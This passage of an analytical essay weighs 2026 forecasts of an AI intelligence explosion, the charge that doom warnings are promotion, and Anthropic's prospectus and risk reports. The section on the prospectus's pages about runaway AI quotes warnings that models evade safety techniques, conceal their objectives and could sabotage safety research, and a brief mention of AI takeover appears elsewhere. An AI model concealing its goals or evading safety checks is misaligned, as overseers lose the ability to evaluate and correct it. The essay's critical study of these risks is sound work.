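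In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent instead of the predicted 85. The speed-up of AI research, on which the predicted explosion depends, was also behind the forecast, mainly because their group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

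By then the forecast dates had moved later. The group tracks a milestone before the intelligence explosion that it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so the forecasters assumed a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and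 Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of dating the milestone, based on programmers' speed-ups and company revenue. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given even odds that it would happen before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That standard is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, so definitions cannot explain why the institute's experts gave a date more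 than twenty years later. But those experts answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of a twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

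A result so unlikely under a model may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. The 1.7 figure also depends on how much credit AI deserves. Crediting AI with four fifths of a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If Tadepalli is right that AI labor deserves only 44 percent of the credit, the result is 2^0.44, or about 1.4.

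The group checked its conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which also gave dates in 2027. They are not all independent. One extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and another extends the recent rate of progress that METR measured at the company, so an error in the data from Anthropic could affect several of the extrapolations.

Other observers have also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He also notes that many skeptics remain. Because much of this change followed a single report, the number of people who changed their minds is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

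### Do interested parties forecast too high?

If company leaders inflate their forecasts to attract money, the events they predict should tend to happen late or never. Events predicted by people with nothing to sell should happen early about as often as late.

The leaders' record fits the charge. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies:

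- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The scorecard covers the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and it counts a near miss the same as a distant one. Amodei's prediction was a fairly near miss, since Claude's share of the code at his company had passed 80 percent five months after the deadline. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to eighteen months.

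Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, but eighteen months is three times as long as six. When OpenAI announced its date for AI that builds its own successors, March 2028, it was 21 months away. If the delay never exceeds a year, the latest date would be March 2029. If the delay can triple the whole period, the latest date would be September 2031. Short forecasts cannot show whether delays to longer ones stay within a year or grow with the length of the forecast.

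The outsiders mostly underestimated AI's abilities, and their errors were often larger than the leaders', which does not fit the simple version of the charge. Accepting the companies' claims and adding a year to their dates would usually have been more accurate than discounting the claims to the superforecasters' level. The comparison is limited because the outsiders mostly forecast test scores and revenue, while several of the leaders' misses concerned broader and vaguer events. The cautious forecasts were right about employment and economic output.

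Repeatedly forecasting too high also does not show that the forecaster is promoting something. The AI Futures Project sells no AI and calls for a pause in development, yet progress on most of its measures was slower than in its scenario. Enthusiasm, or a habit of describing the fastest plausible path, can produce the same error as a sales pitch. The record is therefore grounds for moderate skepticism about the dates company leaders give, especially for effects outside the laboratory, but not for dismissing what they say about AI's abilities.

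### Why good benchmark forecasts do not confirm a runaway loop

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores by extending a trend. Predicting an intelligence explosion means claiming that AI's own contribution will make the trend steeper and steeper, and someone can be good at forecasting benchmarks without any special insight into whether that will happen. The parts of "AI 2027" that anyone can grade so far describe the years before the explosion it predicts.

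A test result should change someone's view of the loop only if that result is more likely when an explosion is coming than when it is not. Participants in the METR pilot applied this reasoning to RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. Both groups said they would learn little from a score above the human level, since many already expected AI to reach it by 2027.

Success at month-long, open-ended research projects would have influenced the superforecasters more, raising their median probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029 from 8 to 18 percent. That shift implies that they considered such success about 2.5 times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it is not. The experts' median would have barely moved, from 20 to 20.5 percent. Both groups would still have thought the acceleration improbable. Only a consensus among experts that AI could replace human researchers would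 have raised the experts' estimate above 50 percent.

Measurements of AI's effect on researchers are more directly relevant to the loop than test scores, but less reliable. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested treating the point at which AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive as a sign of an approaching explosion. If the informal reports from Anthropic's staff are right, AI has already reached that point, but METR's early trial showed that such self-reports can be far off.

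## The argument that the narrative is promotion

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that profit when people believe it. In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued that this financial motive explains the story of an intelligence explosion better than the evidence does.

The debate began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Soon afterward the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior researcher could have such an effect. Critics mostly treat extinction and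 an intelligence explosion as one story. They are different predictions, but warnings of extinction often rely on an explosion to turn today's chatbots into machines that nobody can control.

The strongest version of the critics' argument does not require anyone to be lying. AI companies spend enormous sums years before they can earn them back, so they have to persuade investors with promises about the future. A machine that improves itself until it outperforms everyone would justify almost any amount of spending now. Warning that the machine may be deadly also implies that it will be powerful, and makes the company look responsible. Nobody can check the promise today. A story with these advantages would spread whether or not it was true, so its popularity, even among clever and sincere people, is no reason to believe it.

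Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this pattern "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived and often ends in disappointment, but deep hype keeps attention and investment going for much longer by promising to transform civilization at some undefined date. Defining the technology broadly also helps, because its backers can change what they promise after a failure. The description fits a singularity in 2045 better than it fits OpenAI's forecast for March 2028, which is near enough for people to wait and check.

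The argument combines four theses:

1. The speakers do not believe what they say.
2. They believe it because believing it pays.
3. The story brings in money and status, whatever the speakers believe.
4. The story draws attention away from harms that AI causes now.

Each needs different evidence, and few of the critics hold all four.

### Criti-hype

Critics often call the companies' warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot work as advertised, describes criti-hype as criticism that both depends on hype and adds to it. Vinsel was complaining about critics who accept a company's boasts but call the result frightening instead of wonderful. The paper's example is "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the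 European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works. Campaigners later shifted attention to the harm the software was already doing.

The same argument was made earlier about social media. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that alarm over disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch, since ads that can swing a presidential election can presumably also sell shoes. Another journalist, Brian Merchant, applied this reasoning to OpenAI. He thought people would buy the company's product for its "fearsome power".

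In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to the industry's own staff as well as outside critics. He calls murderous superintelligence the dark counterpart of the singularity, since both depend on a machine that improves itself beyond human understanding.

Calling a warning criti-hype does not show that it is false, because the term already implies that it is. For example, alarm about the influence of Facebook's advertisements was hype only if they had little influence. Anyone who calls a warning about recursive self-improvement criti-hype therefore has to show, with measurements or models, that the self-improvement loop is weak.

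### Are the speakers lying?

Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers saw company leaders' predictions of human-level AI as marketing spin. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said that the companies needed their big investments to pay off. He parodied their message: the technology is so dangerous that only I can operate it, so I will sacrifice myself on your behalf, and you will then depend on me. Barfield also cites a survey in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Their doubts about the methods do not imply that they thought the companies were dishonest.

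In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) raises the possibility that the narrative is bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that aims to persuade without any interest in the truth. Such speech falls between sincerity and lying. This charge is harder to refute than a charge of lying, because the absence of a memo admitting that the claim was false is not evidence against it. A speaker who never asked whether the claim was true would have had no reason to write one.

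But the idea is much older than the industry. Good's argument dates from 1965. A post called *AI Doomerism in 1879* finds a related worry in a book by the novelist George Eliot, whose narrator fears that machines will surpass human ability and imagines one "for drawing the right conclusion". Prominent scholars who do not work for AI companies share the concern today. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and in September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

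*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) offers a weaker defense. It points out that Elon Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of using warnings to increase sales. But a donation can also improve the donor's reputation, so it is weak evidence of what he believed.

Most of the autumn critics do not press the accusation. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) had described the people who warn about AI as serious people who "mean the words they use". Williams rejects a comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that did not work, because AI verifiably works in many fields. These points make deliberate deceit a poor explanation for the belief as a whole, though some executives may still be using an old idea cynically.

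### Do they believe it because it pays?

Philip Ball makes the subtler accusation that the industry has fooled itself. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. In his longer essay, Ball says technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us cannot understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the right response is to challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

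Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that optimists choose to work at AI companies, an explanation that some of Field and colleagues' interviewees also offered. If so, these employees were optimistic before the companies paid them.

Researchers could test whether pay creates the belief or optimists choose the jobs by asking people for their forecasts before they join an AI company, while they work there and after they leave. In the first case, the forecasts should shift after people join, and in the second, they should already be high. Coxon and Hinton, the best-known people to leave, both kept warning after they resigned, which suggests that people can keep the belief after the pay stops, although those who resign in protest are unlikely to be representative.

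Being right is also a reward, and a scientist can want it as badly as an executive wants money. Schneier on Security observes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio appear "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits, after years of arguing with people who doubted that computers could imitate the mind.

Even a complete explanation of why people hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. A chemist may believe in a drug because its manufacturer pays her, but the drug may still work, and she has seen the trial data. AI researchers' jobs likewise give them both a bias and early access to unreleased models. Ball's claim that insiders are less reliable is true only if their bias outweighs their knowledge, and the forecasting record is mixed on that. Company leaders predicted dates that were too early, but many outsiders made larger errors by underestimating AI's abilities.

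### Selling danger

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI help to sell it, "intentional or not". He reasons that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing seems more powerful than something that could end civilization. A technology capable of that would surely also be able to handle routine tasks such as answering emails. He notes that researchers and executives published a similar alarm in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Coxon had insisted that the fear of extinction was no marketing stunt. Serazio replies that the same warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

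*The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the charge of promotion to the intelligence explosion, on which Anthropic's research arm had just published an agenda. It observes that companies like Anthropic regularly issue such warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

The timing alone does not show that the warnings caused the investment that followed them, and in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence that they did. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the fear of AI. They add that tobacco and energy companies facing regulation usually minimized the dangers of their products. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns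 on AI risk and so has its own interest in the debate.

Cal Newport calls the AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". To show how absurd the companies sound, his *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The example also shows a limit of Serazio's mechanism, which is that danger can sell a product only when it is evidence of power. Ford would gain nothing from its report because a fire risk is only a defect in a truck. If companies use warnings as advertising, they should be much quicker to publicize a model that might outwit everyone than one that gives a patient the wrong dose.

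If talk of superintelligence sells anything, it probably sells shares to investors, jobs to recruits or policies to governments, rather than products to consumers. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with advertisements showing AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Even the effect on investors is uncertain, since AI stocks fell during the September alarm, though many things move share prices over a few days.

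Seymour thinks the warnings mainly serve to justify building the technology faster. If it is dangerous and somebody will build it anyway, the argument goes, then conscientious people should build it first. He says such fears were part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. His account seems closer than Serazio's to how the companies explain themselves, and it doesn't depend on fear selling subscriptions.

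Seymour also argues on technical grounds, in his Jacobin essay, that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the warnings confuse the goals observers ascribe to a machine with goals that actually drive it. If he is right, that weakens the case that AI will turn on people. It hardly affects the case for an intelligence explosion, because a system without goals of its own could still write a better training program.

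The story plausibly makes money, though nobody has measured how much. It could still be true, just as a flood forecast can be accurate even if a manufacturer of flood barriers profits from it.

### What the headlines leave out

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers it a waste of time to speculate about what billionaires believe. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

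Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk make the public less concerned about immediate harms. In three survey experiments in 2024, they randomly divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, one read about immediate harms, one read about benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout.

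One result did favor Lennard's view. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following years of news coverage, and Lennard's complaint concerns powerful institutions more than ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians have not been distracted either. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current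 problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the distraction thesis predicts, though this is only one state.

Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg said that current problems deserved our full attention while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which was also building large AI models. And if an intelligence explosion is near, the attention it gets is not a distraction, so the forecast has to be judged first.

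### An old story about the end of the world

Another group of critics thinks the singularity is religion in technical language. Lindsay lists its parallels with eschatology, the theology of the end of the world. In the singularity story, a godlike machine arrives on a prophesied date, the faithful upload their minds and live forever, and everyone else suffers the apocalypse. He adds that visions of both paradise and doom help sell AI products and policies. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

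In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to seven movements, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind these movements descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that AI developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because researchers can write safety procedures for those. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the seven movements as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative.

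This history is hard to reconcile with the charge of cynicism. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, long before OpenAI or Anthropic had anything to sell. If its ideas motivate the people who run AI companies, those people are believers, and a critic who calls them zealots can't easily call them con artists too.

A resemblance to religion also does not make a prediction false. Descriptions of nuclear war resemble the Book of Revelation, but nuclear war is a real danger. The comparison works best against the claim that human history is about to change radically, which rests almost entirely on argument and extrapolation. It hardly weakens the claim that AI speeds up AI research, for which there is evidence from benchmark trends and experiments. Religious believers have often kept their faith after a failed prophecy by choosing a new date, so it is worth recording now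 what forecasters say will happen by 2028.

### How much to discount an interested witness

Even after these replies, a company's word deserves less weight than a disinterested finding when the company gains from the claim, because it would be likely to make the claim even if it were false.

A company's claim is weaker evidence if the company would probably make it even if it were false. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims such as "AI has doubled our pace of research" are true, and that a company would make each claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. It would then make 27 of the true claims and 42 of the false ones. Of the 69 claims that people hear, 27 would be true, so hearing one should raise their confidence in it from 30 to 39 percent.

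Now suppose an independent investigator would report the same claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. That gives 24 true reports and 14 false ones, and belief rises to 63 percent. Although the investigator is less likely than the company to report a true claim, her report is stronger evidence because she seldom reports a false one.

The table extends the example, always starting from 30 percent. All of the probabilities are illustrations.

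| What people hear | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent investigator confirms the claim | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| An investigator confirms it, but the company hides key evidence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% |
| The company makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| A company that would say it in any case makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
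| The company stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |

Even a reader who completely distrusts the company should only return to their earlier belief of 30 percent. Many critics go further and treat a company's stake in a claim as evidence that the claim is false. This inference would be right only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

A company's silence can be more informative than its announcements. If a company has every reason to announce an acceleration and does not, belief that one is happening should fall to about 10 percent. Admissions that hurt the company making them also deserve extra weight. Anthropic's statement that Claude still lags in choosing research problems is more credible than its praise of Claude's coding, because the company had less reason to invent a weakness.

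Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. If four companies make the claim and all want to impress the same investors, the first statement already contains most of the information, and belief should stay close to 39 percent. If the four statements were independent, belief would rise to 68 percent.

METR's assessment of Anthropic belongs somewhere near the second row because of Anthropic's redactions. How much the assessment should change anyone's view depends on how likely it is that METR would have reached the same conclusion if there had been no real acceleration.

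### Skeptics with something to sell

People who deny that an explosion is coming can also benefit from their position. Newport's byline on *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* mentions his book *Deep Work*. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us* and wrote the essay for a site that reserves such articles for paying subscribers. The day before, the site had published the opposite view by Nate Soares, who has a book predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor of the companies whose forecasts he disputed, when he told AFP in 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

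Suppose a skeptic who wants to keep an audience would deny the claim with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true. The denial should lower belief in the claim from 30 to 22 percent. If the company asserts the claim and the skeptic denies it, the two statements cancel out and belief stays at 30 percent.

How much to discount a claim depends on how predictable the speaker is, whether the speaker is a podcaster or a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The amount of money involved matters only if it makes the speaker more predictable. A critic who has built a career on doubting technology companies may be as predictable as a chief executive. The main difference between the two sides is what they know. Companies have private measurements and choose which to publish, while most skeptics work from public information.

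The discount also applies only to claims that people must take on trust. Anyone can check the algebra in a growth model or rerun the statistics on public benchmark scores, regardless of who did the work first. The discount does apply to the redacted parts of METR's assessment and to informal reports that staff have become twelve times as productive, because nobody outside Anthropic can check them.

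## What AI companies told investors, regulators and the public

In 2026 Anthropic described the same research to readers of its website, outside safety reviewers and prospective shareholders. Outsiders can't check most of the company's data, but they can compare these accounts.

If talk of an intelligence explosion is mainly promotion, a company should make bigger claims as it gets closer to raising money, save the boldest for the audiences it wants to impress, and give up nothing by making them. If the speakers are sincere, their claims should follow the evidence, they should say the same things in private as in public, and their companies should sometimes act on the belief even when doing so hurts their business.

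### Warnings and the calendar of a share sale

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic issued its warning about self-improving AI three days later. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion at the time.

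The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks because AI companies raise money so often. If a company raises money twice a year, and a warning counts as well timed when it comes within a month before or after a round, a third of the year qualifies. A proper test would list every strong claim the company has made about self-improvement and count how many fall in those periods, whereas critics usually cite single examples.

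Anthropic's claims grew as its share sale approached. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. On November 2, seventeen days before its shares began trading, it told investors that AI might be about to roughly double that speed. But the evidence also grew over those months, and METR, which had no shares to sell, concluded that progress had about doubled. A company following its own data would also have raised its estimate that autumn, so the timing fits promotion and sincere belief equally well.

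Statements made after the share sale are more useful, because the company then has less need to impress buyers. In December, two weeks after trading began, Kaplan said that better algorithms had dominated recent progress, and he did not back away from the earlier claims. But this is only one statement, and a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

### What the prospectus says about the loop

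Anthropic made its offer public on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes what investors would be buying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan and equates it with recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

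This message would suit a promoter's prospectus because it offers investors an enormous reward and a reason to invest now, before a competitor gets it first. But Anthropic's plan does not imply an intelligence explosion, because AI could take over all of the company's research without setting off runaway growth.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the company has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, compared with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if its business keeps growing fast. Executives who expected AI progress to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But a company with commitments this large also needs an extraordinary story to tell its investors, and a company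 that expected sales to grow rapidly without an intelligence explosion might buy just as much computing power.

### What the law punishes

The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that existential risk had long been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss. The company's officers and directors would sign any registration statement that repeated what it had said about that risk.

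Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or misleads them by omitting a fact. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sell the shares, who escape liability if they show that they investigated with reasonable care. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a registration statement, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

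The Supreme Court set the rule for predictions and opinions in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. An opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement if the speaker sincerely held it. It can still mislead if the speaker left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If shareholders sued over "closing the loop", a court might therefore have to consider whether Anthropic's executives believed what they wrote, which is much the same question the critics ask.

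This makes it risky for a company to be insincere about its business plan, but it tends to encourage excessive warnings. Shareholders sue when the share price falls, and they typically complain that the company hid a danger. A company is unlikely to be sued for listing a danger that never arrives, so its lawyers have good reason to list too many.

The length of Anthropic's warnings is poor evidence of what the company believes. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400.

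### The pages on runaway AI

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it acknowledges also exists "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the damage from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

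Anthropic told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that Claude contributes to the company's own research. Claude also does a growing share of the safety research, so a model that misbehaved inside the company could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their safety "may decline as a result".

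These last admissions make poor advertising. Anthropic courts business customers by presenting itself as the careful AI company, as Ortutay notes, yet here it concedes that it may become less able to check its own product. The concession suggests that its executives consider the problem real enough that omitting it could invite a lawsuit. Because they have that legal motive, it does not prove that they are deeply worried about the problem.

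The founders' letter at the front of the filing is much closer to what critics describe. The founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a consequence of the power. This fits Serazio's argument that warnings help to sell AI.

But if fear of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic's prospectus should emphasize it. The prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' filings, but more restrained than Anthropic's own leaders. According to Nolan, chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in impersonal language. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for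 safety.

The message differed between audiences, as the promotion thesis predicts, but investors got the less alarming version. This counts against the idea that companies use doom to attract investors. It also makes Anthropic look less candid, because if Amodei's estimate is sincere, the company gave investors a milder version of it.

### "May imminently meet"

A week after the first filing, Anthropic submitted its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. As Cotra quotes it, the company now said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling caused by AI. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that the company told the news site TechCrunch its current models had not met the threshold.

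Three days later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the company's own policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The difference matters legally because US courts have let shareholders sue over warnings that something might happen when it had already happened. If Anthropic's executives privately agreed with Cotra in early November, the warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold gave investors too little information.

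Lawyers may have shaped the wording more than marketers did. METR's access to the company's data had ended on October 29, and Anthropic had the right to redact the report, so it had good reason to expect that investors would soon read about a doubling. A company in that position would want to address the subject in its prospectus first. This is an inference from the dates, but it explains the sentence's timing without assuming that Anthropic expected the sentence to raise the share price.

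### A safety report that erred toward reassurance

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The incentives differ from those in a blog post because a company that reports a very capable model may have to introduce new safeguards, which gives it a reason to make the model look weaker.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the faults in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research, and so increase the risk, well before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the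 report's evidence.

METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The report was also out of date. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic's argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

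Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but it rested on weak evidence that its model lacked a capability. A company trying to exaggerate self-improvement would have made the opposite mistake, so the February report is evidence against simple hype. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic says what suits it, because a company that tailors its message to each audience might exaggerate capabilities to attract customers but play them down where dangerous ones would bring obligations.

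### Just below two

The August report is a better test because METR read both the public version and a private one. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added a central estimate of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

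METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

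Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate of 1.97, but Anthropic worded it with strange confidence for a number so close to the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty around that estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46 percent chance that the true acceleration exceeded 2. If Anthropic's suspicion that its figure was too high justified lowering the estimate to 1.8, the chance would still be about 25 percent. Readers who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 and felt sure that the threshold was far away.

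The sentence Anthropic published is best described as an understatement. Ordinary uncertainty explains why the private version contained two thoughts in tension, but not why Anthropic gave the public the firmer one. Caution is a poor explanation too, because the cautious course with a warning threshold is to announce that you may have crossed it. Anthropic might have had an innocent reason, such as not wanting competitors to know its exact pace, but it could have written "close to a factor of 2" without telling them much more.

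Other parts of the report make deliberate concealment less likely. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic showed there that its models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, finds that the company kept its rating of "low" for automated research but with noticeably less conviction, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

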